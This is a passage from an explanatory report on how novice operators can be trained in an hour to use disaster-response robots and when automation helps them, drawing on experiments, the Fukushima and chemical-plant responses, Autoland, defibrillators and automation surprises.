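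A supplier's crew would not have been enough for the whole response. Nuclear Engineering International (2012) lists missions by Quince robots as late as July 2012, and a supplier could hardly have kept a crew at the plant for more than a year. Radiation limits also mean that many people have to share the work. TEPCO was right that it would need its own operators, but it may have been wrong to wait for them before starting.

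Hager and colleagues suggest that teaching roboticists about hospitals and other workplaces before a disaster may be more productive in the near term than perfecting last-minute lessons for the staff. This is attractive for hospitals because they resemble one another, but it would help less at a nuclear plant, where the useful knowledge is the position of a particular pipe.

### Twenty-five minutes in a simulator

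The experiment by Chiou, Talha and Stolkin at the University of Birmingham gives the clearest measurements of early learning. Twenty people drove the simulated search-and-rescue robot. Ten used human-initiative control, and ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the software could also switch between the joystick and self-driving.

Everyone first had a standard lesson in a smaller arena. The instructor explained the screen and joystick, then how distances in the picture related to the robot's size, then the self-driving function. The instructor next introduced the two disturbances participants would face, a noisy range finder and a visual puzzle that demanded their attention, and finally covered switching between the joystick and self-driving. To pass, participants had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with both disturbances. Anyone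 who failed repeated it. The training took 20 to 25 minutes.

They then drove the main course five times, going in to find a victim and coming back by the same route. One of the experimenters, who had a lot of practice with the robot, also drove it once under each kind of control. The average times were:

| Who could switch control | First run | Fifth run | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
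| Operator or software | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

The share of the gap that practice closed is the improvement divided by the original distance from the expert:

(290.8 − 280.1) / (290.8 − 273) = 10.7 / 17.8 ≈ 60%

(291.5 − 281.6) / (291.5 − 272) = 9.9 / 19.5 ≈ 51%

Participants closed half of their gap to the expert in five runs, or about 24 minutes of driving, but the gap was small to begin with. On the first run, straight after the lesson, they were only about 7% slower than the expert. The share of the gap closed also depends on a single expert run in each condition. In the first condition it was 60%, but it would have been 72% if the expert had taken three seconds longer and 51% if the expert had taken three seconds less.

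The first run is more relevant to emergencies than the fifth, because an operator in a disaster rarely gets to drive the same route five times, and some of the improvement must have come from knowing the course. People did well on their first attempt, which is more encouraging than their later improvement.

Practice also brought the operators' times closer together. The standard deviation fell from 23.8 seconds to 6.1 in the first group and from 12.8 to 5.2 in the second. A commander might care more about this than about the average, since it is easier to plan with a crew of similar operators than with one that includes somebody very slow.

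The participants were still improving when the experiment ended after about an hour and a quarter. Chiou and colleagues cite a similar result from Armstrong and colleagues, whose participants were still improving after an hour of practice at driving a robot through a narrow opening. An hour is evidently too short for people to reach their best, even at simple driving, but it may be long enough for them to become useful.

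There are several reasons not to expect the same results at a disaster. Participants let the robot drive itself most of the time (71% to 84% of the first run, on average), so their good times were partly due to the software. The expert drove by hand more than they did. The course had no stairs or doors and required no arm movements, and participants knew what the disturbances would be, though not exactly when they would come. Participants also wore ordinary clothes and had slept.

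### An hour with a real arm

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes less encouraging results from a five-day exercise in Germany. Kerntechnische Hilfdienst (KHG), an organisation that nuclear companies set up in 1977, keeps remote-controlled machines and trained crews for nuclear accidents. It invited several robotics researchers to join the exercise as trainee operators.

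The robot, a Telemax, had wheels, retractable flippers, four cameras and an arm with six joints. A person controlled every movement, and the touchscreen had separate modes for the wheels, the flippers, the cameras and the arm. The trainees first drove it in a wide open space. In a warm-up mission, they then steered it out of a crowded warehouse and into a badly lit tent, where they stacked six small wooden pieces into a slide and released a steel ball at the top.

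The main mission was to remove a supposedly radioactive object the size of an AA battery from a mock-up room. The trainee hooked a wire loop over the door handle and had to reverse the robot while moving its arm to swing the door open. The robot extended its flippers to cross a ramp and retracted them once inside. The trainee then took the lid off a shielded container, put the object in it, and repeated the sequence backwards to get out. A second, smaller robot followed with a camera to give an outside view.

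Three trainees carried out the mission in about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed guidance from a team member standing in the area as a safety spotter to get the robot out safely. The trainees also made many unnecessary movements as they grew tired and stressed.

Three people are too few for a success rate, and these three had advantages that most emergency operators lack: they were roboticists, nobody was in danger, and KHG's instructors stood by. In a contaminated room there would have been no spotter. On this evidence, a short course can teach a novice to get a robot with an arm into a room, but it doesn't ensure that they can get it out again.

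The main difference from Birmingham is the task. Driving a wheeled robot around a flat course means controlling its speed and direction. An arm with six joints adds six more things to control, and the operator has to judge depth from two-dimensional images. In their guidelines, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin advise longer training for such an arm and a gradual introduction to its controls.

The warm-up is worth copying. The trainees thought it improved the coordination of mind, eyes and hands, but nobody tried the main mission without it, so its effect is unknown. It serves a different purpose from a lesson, because an experienced operator who has not touched a robot for six months may remember every button and still need ten minutes to get the feel of it back. Murphy's proposal for a warm-up area at disasters has the same purpose. A warm-up costs little. KHG used wooden blocks and a tent, and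 S.H.'s team used its own damaged offices.

### What Japan teaches now

After the accident, JAEA set up graded classes for people who may have to operate robots at its own facilities. Chiba, Nishiyama and colleagues (2019), in *Training Programs of Emergency Response Robots Operation for Operators*, give the contents minute by minute. The courses cover small tracked robots for scouting, larger ones that carry an arm or long tongs, and small remote-controlled helicopters. The practice sessions add up as follows, in minutes:

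| Machine | Beginner | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting robot | 120 | 100 |
| Working robot | 125 | 105 |
| Helicopter | 140 | 55 |
| Total | 385 | 260 |

The two classes together last 10 hours 45 minutes, and an advanced class follows. A trainee gets three to four hours on a single machine.

The order of the lessons matters as much as their length. Beginners watch the scouting robot directly the whole time as they start it, drive it forwards and backwards, turn it, shut it down and take it over a step about 10 centimetres high. They use the arm to pick up a 5-centimetre block of wood and stand it on another desk a metre away. They don't work from the camera picture alone until the intermediate class, where they first do each exercise once by eye.

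The two-hour beginner course on the scouting robot does not include driving it out of sight, which an accident would certainly require. JAEA's instructors evidently think the basics should come first. JAEA's *Operating Robots Entering the Accident Site on Behalf of a Person* says camera-only driving is much more difficult, because a flat picture makes distance hard to judge. The Birmingham participants saw their robot only on a screen and coped well, but their course was flat and the robot could steer itself.

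Helicopter trainees start on a model that is powered through a wire and does not break easily when it falls. They must hover steadily before moving to the next aircraft, and again before flying the type meant for real accidents. Each class also ends with a test. The Birmingham lesson also required people to show they had the skill before moving on, which suits emergencies because people learn at different speeds. Chiou and colleagues contrast this approach with a study in which training stopped after three successes in a row or after 15 minutes, whichever came first. With that time limit, the slowest learners start work without having shown that they can do it.

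JAEA trains its operators only once or twice a year, so every session starts with a review of the last one. JAEA had 24 trainees in April 2021. The syllabus lists what experienced instructors think people need and doesn't measure what they learn, but it is a great improvement on 2011, when the agency's emergency robots had no trained operators.

*Training platform for rescue robot operation and pair operations of multi-robots* (2013) covers a skill that these lessons leave out, operating several robots at once. Workers at Fukushima did this in changing conditions with no previous experience of robots. The paper describes a simulator in which operators practise in pairs, and concludes from an experiment that it is useful for training. S.H.'s team had learned from experience to always send PackBots in pairs, so that one could relay the radio signal or help if the other got stuck.

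### Planning a single hour

The following plan is for a site where a robot has arrived, the mission starts in a little over an hour, and nobody has used the machine. The plan is a judgement based on the cases, because no experiment described here compares one lesson with another.

The instructor should first choose trainees, looking for people who know the building and letting several of them try the controller for a few minutes, since seniority is a poor guide to who will drive well. If the best driver isn't the person who knows the site best, the two can learn together as driver and navigator.

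The first ten minutes should cover starting the robot, stopping it, and telling which mode it is in. The trainee can then drive a short course while watching the robot, and immediately repeat it using only the camera feed. Driving by camera feels different, and someone with only an hour to train won't have a later class in which to learn that. Trainees should wear their gloves and mask during this practice.

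The trainee should then spend about half an hour practising the hardest movement the mission requires, in a place as much like the real one as possible. General driving skill will improve during the mission, but the trainee may get only one attempt at a difficult turn. If the robot has to turn on a landing, the trainee should practise on a landing of the same width. If the job needs delicate work with an arm, an hour of training is probably not enough, and the commander should look for an expert or a simpler job.

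The pupil should spend the remaining time practising the way out. The German trainees needed help to remove their robot, the PackBots slipped on the slope back to the exit, and Quince was lost after it had finished its survey. On the return, the operator is more tired and the cable is longer. The rehearsal should therefore end with the robot back at its starting point. A pupil who cannot bring it back unaided from a harmless room should not yet take it into a dangerous one, unless the commander has decided that the information is worth risking the robot.

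## How much the machine should do by itself

An hour's lesson leaves out most of what a robot can do, but a person who only has to click on a destination does not need to know how to steer. Automation also helps whoever is available. *Using Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction to Bound Performance in a Search Task* (Nielsen, Few and Athey, 2008) points out that training improves only the person who receives it. If that person is busy or absent, performance depends on what the replacement knows.

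Driving a robot by hand takes up a large part of a mission. In January 2011, professional first responders drove remote-controlled robots around crashed cars, a motorbike and debris in a large garage at the Dortmund fire department's training centre. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, by Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, reports that the responders spent about half their time navigating and about a third of the rest looking for a way through, which adds up to about two-thirds of the mission.

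In the same exercise, the responders sketched the scene as they went, and most of the objects on their maps were within a metre of their true positions. They may have learned the layout so well because they had to steer through it, so people who don't drive might not learn it as well.

A more serious objection is that someone who has never steered a robot can't easily tell when it is steering badly, and may be unable to take over when it does. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an account of 16 search-and-rescue missions, reports that operators several times could not tell what the robots were trying to do. An operator who doesn't know why a robot has turned left cannot distinguish a sensible detour from a mistake. The confusion hardly mattered in one mission, where by the operator's account the robots "eventually" got where they needed to go.

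The Birmingham experiment does not settle the matter, because its novices had already met the disturbance that spoiled the robot's driving during their lesson.

### The dirty-bomb experiment

*How Training and Experience Affect the Benefits of Autonomy* (Bruemmer, Nielsen and Gertman, 2008) describes a test at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site. Eighteen people sat in a trailer outside an abandoned building and used a PackBot robot with an added laser scanner and radiation detector to search the building for two sealed sources of radioactive caesium. They had to mark the sources on a paper floor plan, which they knew was only about 80% correct, and bring the robot back to its starting point.

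The participants were experts of different kinds:

- seven military bomb-disposal specialists, who had used PackBots in the field and had trained for dirty bombs;
- six responders who had trained for dirty bombs but had never used a robot;
- five nuclear engineers, who understood radiation but had no experience of emergencies or robots.

Everyone received a classroom lesson, an 11-page manual and supervised practice, which generally took less than 15 minutes. The responders and engineers were therefore untrained operators in the strict sense.

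Each person did the search in three modes, in varying order and with the sources in new places. In the joystick mode they had live video and a radiation meter. The second mode added a map that the robot drew as it moved, with coloured marks for the radiation readings. In the target mode they dragged an icon across this map and the robot planned a route to it. In all three modes the robot blocked commands that would drive it into an obstacle, so even the joystick drivers had some help.

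Two researchers scored how accurately each person had placed the sources on the plan. A score of 18 to 20 was "excellent" and meant an error of about a metre or less.

| | Joystick | Joystick and map | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, everyone | 14.2 | 15.5 | 17.7 |
| Excellent scores, bomb-disposal specialists | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Standard deviation, bomb-disposal specialists | 5.36 | 4.26 | 1.40 |
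| Standard deviation, responders new to robots | 5.65 | 6.98 | 1.33 |

The responders' average rose the most, from 10.2 with the joystick to 17.8 in the target mode, just below the bomb-disposal specialists' average. On this measure, less than 15 minutes of practice and a self-driving robot made up for the one to two years the specialists had spent using PackBots. The map alone did not make the responders more consistent, so the route planning seems to have mattered.

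The responders' joystick score was surprisingly low, though. If all 18 people counted equally, the whole group earned 18 × 14.2 ≈ 256 points. The six responders earned 61, or about 10 each. The seven specialists can't have earned more than about 134, because 43% of their scores were below 18. That leaves at least 60 points for the five engineers, or 12 each. The engineers, who knew neither robots nor emergencies, therefore did better with the joystick than the trained responders, and some of the responders' improvement may just be recovery from a bad set of joystick runs.

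The engineers gained very little from the target mode and nothing from the map. Bruemmer and colleagues explain that the other two groups had learned a method for finding a source and could apply it once they no longer had to think about steering. The engineers made up their own methods or wandered. One tried to take the robot out of the building to measure the radiation from outside, and became very frustrated when this failed.

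Five people is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible and useful to a commander. Automation made up for a lack of skill with the robot, but not for a lack of knowledge of the job. If a self-driving robot arrives and nobody has used it, the commander should give it to someone who has done this kind of search before. Knowing the science behind the hazard is not an adequate substitute for that experience.

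The engineers also liked the automation less. Two of the five engineers preferred the target mode, compared with 11 of the 13 specialists and responders. The experiment's sponsor had expected experienced robot drivers to be the reluctant ones, and an earlier study at the laboratory had found that expert drivers often resisted automation. Many of those drivers' complaints about the robot's behavior were valid.

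The original analysis found no significant difference in time between the modes. Nielsen and colleagues later had three researchers sort the searches into swift and meticulous ones, using images of the robots' routes. Swift searchers took about 12 minutes in either the joystick or the target mode. Meticulous searchers averaged about 22 minutes with the joystick and 15 in the target mode, 32% less, apparently because the robot kept up its speed through turns where a person slowed down. The slowest search took 30 minutes by joystick and 18 in the target mode, while the fastest took about 8 in both. Automation therefore shortened the slowest searches most, which is useful when a commander can't choose who operates the robot.

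*Evaluating Robot Technologies as Tools to Explore Radiological and Other Hazardous Environments* (Nielsen, Gertman and colleagues, 2008) reports a second experiment, with a more dramatic result. Ten people with emergency training, half of whom also had significant robot training, searched underground bunkers for an ammonia source. Each used both the Idaho robot and an Army PackBot. They drove the PackBot by hand with two puck-shaped controls and various levers and switches.

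The average time fell from 12.8 minutes to 6.0 in a simple bunker and from 16.1 to 8.1 in a complex one. The Army robot hit obstacles 81 times, about four per run, and the Idaho robot hit none. The two robots also had different screens and controls, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from automation. The laboratory was testing its own system in both experiments, and the floors were flat and the obstacles large, which suits a robot that navigates by laser.

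### Dividing the job

The target mode's best feature may be how it divides the work. Emergency crews had told the laboratory they wanted a "click and go" function to get the robot to the scene and more direct control near the hazard. The designers tied the amount of automation to the icon's position. The robot plans a route to a distant icon and follows a close one, so a novice can get more or less help without learning the names of any modes.

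Engineers often describe automation in levels, from none to full. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes a 2012 report to the US Defense Department that called such levels "unproductive" as a basis for planning development. They are not much help in planning for novices either. The Idaho robot, for example, was highly automated at driving but did nothing to decide where to search, and its best users were people who could decide that themselves.

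### Why working automation stays switched off

Results like these are almost two decades old, yet people still drive most disaster robots by hand. In their paper on mixed-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues give three reasons. Disaster sites are disordered and keep changing, which makes them hard for software to navigate. Some decisions need a person, such as judging whether a victim is alive. And industries where a mistake could be catastrophic tend to distrust autonomous systems. Some of the robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions, but the operators drove them entirely by hand.

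Distrust is partly a design problem. Kruijff and colleagues argue that operators need to see whether a robot is doing something, what it is doing and why, and whether it has registered the task as complete. Operators who don't know what to expect will go back to driving by hand, however capable the robot is. This is sensible for the individual, because a slow robot under control is better than a fast, unpredictable one. But it means a designer can spend years on a function that nobody uses because the display is unclear.

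Organisations are cautious about autonomy for similar reasons. KHG, which ran the German exercise, uses robots with no autonomous functions. Chiou and colleagues found that KHG preferred simple equipment that would run reliably at any hour.

These explanations all assume that the automation would work if people let it. At a German chemical plant in November 2024, the operators wanted to use the automation but could not.

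### Opening a valve by remote control

*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers discovered a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor two weeks after a fire at the plant. The gas was sensitive to shock, so the authorities kept everyone about 200 metres away and stopped production. The mission was to open a valve beside the reactor so that an inert gas could flow in and make the contents safe, but turning the valve might set off an explosion.

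A task force of rescue-robot specialists, university researchers and emergency services brought a Telemax, the same make that KHG used in its exercise. It was small enough to carry up the narrow staircase. The researchers had already built a box of equipment for it, with a laser scanner, depth and thermal cameras, and computers running software to help the operator explore.

The team had to remove the box because it needed a Wi-Fi link over more than 200 metres, which they could not set up in the time available, partly because nobody could enter the building and its steel-reinforced walls weakened the signal. The manufacturer's own radio could cover the distance with two repeaters on nearby roofs, but it lacked the bandwidth for the extra data. The box was also not sealed against water or corrosive vapour, and the air in the building might have contained hydrochloric acid. Without the box,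 the operators had three camera views, a diagram of the robot's joints and manual control.

Preparation made up for some of the loss. The team practised on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach it only by raising itself on its flippers, at some risk of tipping over. The plant's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the end, which could pull a lever without the exact positioning a gripper needs. The team marked the loop with yellow tape to make it visible in the dark, and fixed the extension firmly to the gripper because dropping it could have caused an explosion.

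The operators then steered the robot by hand around debris and hanging metal in poor light. They took about ten minutes to cover the short distance to the valve. A member of the plant's crisis team watched with them, recognised the reactor in the camera picture and helped them choose the right valve. They opened it, and a drone outside filmed a flowmeter that confirmed the gas was flowing. A second drone was supposed to give the operators another view inside the building, but its radio signal could not get through.

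Lichtenfeld and colleagues believe that automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, since everyone knew where the reactor was. It would have freed the operators to watch the surroundings. It could not have saved much time, because the drive took only ten minutes of a mission that also required a rehearsal and a new tool. Help keeping the robot upright might have been more useful, given what a fall could have done. The researchers also acknowledge that no one can guarantee experimental software will be completely reliable, and a bug would have been dangerous in a building full of shock-sensitive gas.

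These operators knew their robot well, so losing the automation made their work a little less comfortable and a few minutes slower. A novice who had only been taught to click on a map would have had to learn manual driving that morning. The plant employee could still help after the Wi-Fi was lost, because that required only a camera picture and someone to talk to.

### Woods's law

*Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (2004), by the engineer David Woods, Tittle and colleagues, argues that developers underestimate how much a robot will have to coordinate with people once it leaves the laboratory. It gives a general rule that any robot people deploy "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", which creates or worsens "a shortfall in mechanisms for coordination with human problem holders", the people who need the job done. Kruijff and colleagues quote the rule under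 its original name, "(Robin) Murphy's Law", a play on the roboticist's name and the older law that anything that can go wrong will.

The second half of the law matters more for novices. A designer who expects a robot to drive itself will put little effort into the manual controls, the display or the means of calling for help. When the automation fails, the operator needs all of these and finds them badly made. The operator must then do whatever part of the job the machine can't, and is least prepared to do it if the designer had counted on a novice.

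The law is a good planning assumption for a robot in a damaged building, although it is a generalisation from experience and "any" is too strong, as the next two devices show. A designer should therefore build the manual mode first and test it on people who have had the same short lesson as the eventual users. The assistance should run on the robot itself where possible, so that it does not depend on a strong radio link, and the sensors it needs should survive wherever the robot goes. The screen should show which functions are currently available. A site expert should also be able to easily see the picture and speak to the operator, as the plant employee did.

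Trainers can apply the law too. Even if the robot normally drives itself, trainees who have only an hour should spend some of it driving with the assistance switched off. A novice who can't do this at all should send the robot only into places where the commander could accept leaving it behind.

### Defibrillators

Some machines work well for users with no training. One is the automated external defibrillator, which treats cardiac arrest by giving the heart an electric shock. The rescuer switches it on and follows spoken instructions to stick two pads to the patient's chest. The machine then analyses the heart's rhythm and permits a shock only if a shock can treat that rhythm. The rescuer has to stand clear and, on many models, press a button to deliver the shock.

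Gundry, Comess and colleagues (1999), in *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, tested how well novices could do the steps the device leaves to its operator. Fifteen sixth-grade children, aged about 11 or 12, and 22 emergency medical technicians or paramedics each treated a mannequin in a mock cardiac arrest. The children had never used the device. They averaged 90 seconds from arrival to shock, and the professionals averaged 67. Everyone placed the pads acceptably and kept clear during the shock.

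The two groups' times overlapped, with the fastest child taking 69 seconds and the slowest professional 87. The test used a mannequin, and the children would probably be slower in a real emergency, when they could be frightened and would have to recognise the cardiac arrest and find the defibrillator. The difference between the groups was so small because the designers had left the most difficult decision, whether to give a shock, to the defibrillator.

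### Landing an aircraft with one button

Garmin's Autoland applies the same idea to a much harder task. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger can press a button to hand control to the system. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a recently approved version can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land. In another aircraft, passengers can start the system from several places in the cabin, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026).

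The first real use of Garmin's Autoland came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the only people aboard were two pilots, so the landing does not prove that a novice can land a plane. Nobody pressed the button, and the system started automatically after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots were conscious and, after some initial confusion, decided to leave the system on and monitor it because flying conditions were complex.

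The landing is good evidence that the machine can work outside a test, but it provides no evidence about whether a frightened passenger would find the button, press it soon enough and then leave the controls alone. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and the landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency.

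Passengers have occasionally landed planes by hand. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) covers US accident investigators' findings on a passenger who safely landed a smaller King Air in 2024 after the pilot had a cardiac arrest. One success by hand and one by machine are too few to compare, but it would be strange to prefer having a passenger land by hand.

The Colorado flight also produced a small failure of coordination. Autoland's automated messages indicated that the pilot was incapacitated, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains that this was untrue. The designers had built the system for an incapacitated pilot, so it reported one even though two healthy pilots were at the controls. Controllers who believed the message would still have treated the flight much as they should have. In a burning building, a false report that the operator is incapacitated could matter more.

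### When a novice can leave it to the machine

A simple comparison shows what these devices have in common. Let h be the chance that a novice makes a serious mistake when working by hand, a the chance that the automation makes one, and r the chance that the novice notices the automation's mistake and puts it right. Automation is then the safer choice if

a × (1 − r) < h

As an invented example, suppose that a novice driving by hand along a clear corridor has a 30% chance of getting the robot stuck, and that the self-driving software has a 5% chance. If the novice can rescue the robot one time in five, the risk with automation is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so the software should drive. In rubble, the software might get stuck 60% of the time and the novice 40%. The risk with automation is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the novice should drive. Whether to use the self-driving function can therefore change from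 one floor of a building to the next.

Training lowers h, because experts make fewer mistakes by hand, but it also raises r, because they are much better at catching the machine's mistakes. Experts can therefore make good use of unreliable automation. For someone who has never used the machine, r may be close to zero, in which case the unsupervised automation has to make fewer mistakes than the novice would by hand.

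Designers can make *a* small by fixing the task in advance and by limiting the machine to surroundings they understand. A defibrillator has one job, and human chests are much alike. Autoland's task is always to land the aircraft at an airport. By contrast, a rescue robot may have to open a door one day and look for a leak the next, in a building whose plan is no longer accurate.

Some mistakes are worse than others, but the inequality counts them all equally. Checks against unsafe actions make the automation's mistakes less harmful. If a defibrillator wrongly withholds a shock, the patient is no worse off than without the device, though a rescuer who relies on it may lose time. If the Idaho robot misjudges a gap and stops, the operator can try another route. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Autoland needs a much lower chance of failure.

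| Machine | Fixed task? | Known surroundings? | What prevents a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Yes | Yes | It gives no shock without a treatable rhythm |
| Autoland | Yes | Mostly | The reliability of the system itself |
| Idaho robot, target mode | Driving only | Flat floors, large obstacles | It stops before it hits something |
| Telemax at the chemical plant | No | No | The operator's caution |

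Full automation suits a novice when the task is fixed, the surroundings are known and the machine checks its own actions. Most disaster robots meet these conditions for only part of a job, and the designer can automate that part, as the Idaho laboratory did with driving. The Michigan helicopter exercise came closer to meeting all three because the organisers had planned the missions, but in a real disaster the task would be less fixed and the surroundings less well known.

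### Giving orders in ordinary language

Speech seems the obvious way for a novice to control a robot, since there are no buttons to learn. Kruijff and colleagues added limited speech control to their rescue system in 2011. The operator could tell the robot to drive in a given direction or go to a landmark, and could also select the landmark on the screen.

Even a short order needs interpretation. If an operator says "go to the car", a robot that follows the order literally will try to reach the centre of the car and run into the door. Firefighters at an accident go where they can see inside the car. The researchers therefore had the robot identify the car, locate its windows and choose a spot with a view through them. The robot could do this because its designers had studied how firefighters search a crash and had built in knowledge about cars. An order to go to "the tank" in a chemical plant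 would have required different knowledge, and at the German plant the operators themselves needed help to find the right reactor.

Kruijff and colleagues concluded that the robot's more urgent need was to give suitable feedback, so that people knew what it was doing. They considered understanding orders a smaller problem, because rescuers use a fairly small range of them. Language models can now interpret a much wider range of requests than the 2011 system could, but this alone does nothing to improve the robot's feedback.

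Letting the operator command the robot in ordinary sentences may even make the problem worse. A map on which the operator can only choose a destination shows at a glance what the robot can do. If the robot accepts any sentence, the task is no longer fixed. The operator can make requests that the designers never considered, and a novice cannot tell which of them the robot can carry out. A safer system would translate the request into one of a few actions that the designers have tested, show the intended route or target on the map, and wait for the operator to confirm it before the robot moves.

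Speech is also a quick way to name a place, and it leaves gloved hands free. But it would be a poor way to guide a loop of metal rope over a valve lever, because the operator has to watch the picture and correct the arm's movement continuously. A fair test would have novices run the same mission by voice and by map, in a noisy place and while wearing a respirator, and include at least one order that the robot cannot carry out.

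## When the machine does something unexpected

At Kilauea, a drone was running a program that should have taken pictures automatically from a set height. An altitude limit stopped it from climbing, so it hovered and took none. Murphy writes that the pilot eventually found the limit, left over from an earlier flight on the US mainland, in a configuration menu.

This was an automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings developed the theory of these events in the 1990s. They based it on airline pilots, who get far more training than anyone can receive during a disaster.

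### How a surprise develops

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such surprises to a gap between what a crew thinks the automation will do and what it does. The gap can arise when a pilot gives a command that suits one mode while the aircraft is in another, or when the automation changes mode on its own because of a sensor reading or a rule in its software.

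The cockpit display shows the change, but it is easy to miss. Pilots complained that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." A crew that misses the change carries on with a wrong idea of what the machine is doing until the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. Woods and Sarter found that in most cases crews noticed the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the display. By then they may have little time to recover.

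The risk of a surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and it gives poor feedback. Even then, most surprises on airliners do no harm because skilled crews catch them, but an untrained operator lacks that skill.

The Kilauea case fits the theory well, except that the drone never changed mode. The limit was hidden in a menu, and Murphy mentions no message explaining the hover. The pilot had good reason to think the drone could climb, because the crew was flying unusually high. Adams, Hart and colleagues report flights at 300 metres in *Use of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems for Tactical Response during Kilauea Volcano*, far above the general limit of 121 metres. The extra height kept the drones in view over longer distances and clear of radio interference from trees and hills, so a limit that was sensible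 on the mainland hindered the crew in Hawaii.

An on-screen message that the drone had reached its altitude limit would have helped a pilot, rested or tired, although a better-rested pilot might well have remembered the setting sooner.

### Why a short lesson makes it worse

Airlines have the same problem on a larger scale. One remark from training managers was, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Many airlines coped by teaching a set of basic modes and leaving pilots to learn the rest on the job. Others taught recipes, which are fixed sequences of steps for common tasks. Woods and Sarter point out the irony that the formal course then covers the easiest parts of the automation, while pilots have to work out the hardest parts themselves.

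They think the basic-modes approach can work if the basics help people learn the rest and the employer supports and checks their later learning. An untrained operator in an emergency has no chance to learn more before the mission, and so first encounters anything the lesson left out while carrying it out.

A short lesson leaves operators poorly prepared for each stage of a surprise. The instructor has usually set the machine up beforehand, so the trainee may never open the menu that contains a hidden setting. A beginner can't tell which small change on a crowded screen matters, and has seen too few normal missions to recognise an odd one quickly. An operator who has learned a list of steps without the reasons for them can do little when they fail except try them again. Woods and Sarter heard of experienced pilots who also persisted too long with a mode that wasn't working, when they could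 have switched to a simpler one.

An hour is too short to teach operators the rare modes, but they can learn how to get out of them in that time. One training manager said, "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." An instructor can put the machine into an unexpected state without warning and have the trainee stop it and return it to a simple mode. The trainee can do this without knowing what caused the problem.

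### Camera trouble at Hurricane Ian

The drone crews who responded to Hurricane Ian in Florida in 2022 were trained, and every squad had taken part in an exercise or a deployment within the previous year. Murphy, Manzini and Peres (2024), in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, still found 51 human errors in the logs of the first 34 missions, only three of which had none.

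The most serious errors involved a software bug. The drone flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but after take-off the software tilted the camera away from straight down. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, give the angle as about 45 degrees, which made the pictures useless for mapping. The squad could not fix the fault, and the drone went out of service. Manzini and colleagues report two lost missions and the later paper reports three, with a day lost each time.

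The pilot's screen showed the live camera picture throughout, and it is easy to see whether a camera is pointing down or towards the horizon. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the pilots were not properly supervising the flight. They class the three losses as human errors because the squads did not fly again with other software. This seems a little harsh, since the software failed first and the drone's movements looked exactly right, which misleadingly suggested that the flight was succeeding.

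Another squad never switched on recording and did not notice after landing that it had no data. On ten missions, pilots did not set the drone to save a file of where it had flown, which the data managers had requested. Of the 16 errors in handling the drone, 13 happened during preparation for flight. Errors in the air are probably undercounted, because the logs mostly recorded problems that showed up in the data afterwards. Murphy and colleagues suggest that software to help crews configure a drone for a particular mission may be more useful than more autonomous flight. Their evidence supports this, at least for mapping work, where the drone could already fly the route.

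### An update during Hurricane Harvey

During Hurricane Harvey, drone crews received a mandatory update that contained a dangerous bug. Pilots could not have found the bug by checking a menu, as they can with an old altitude limit. Murphy does not name the manufacturer or describe what the bug did, so it is unclear how close it came to causing an accident.

The Hurricane Harvey response was a bad time for drone updates. CRASAR's *Hurricane Harvey Deployment for Fort Bend County OEM* (2017) records 119 flights in 11 days, 61 of them on a single day. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems at Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* (Adams, Merrick and Murphy, 2017) reports that the crews used ten models of drone. A 15-minute test flight for each model after an update would have taken two and a half hours in total.

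A software update can also make a pilot's experience a disadvantage. Someone who has flown hundreds of times with the old version expects the drone to behave as it always has, while a beginner at least knows to be careful.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airline crashes show how badly a gap in training can affect professionals. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and the new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the tail stabiliser to bring the nose down.

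The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The system worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It acted if either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

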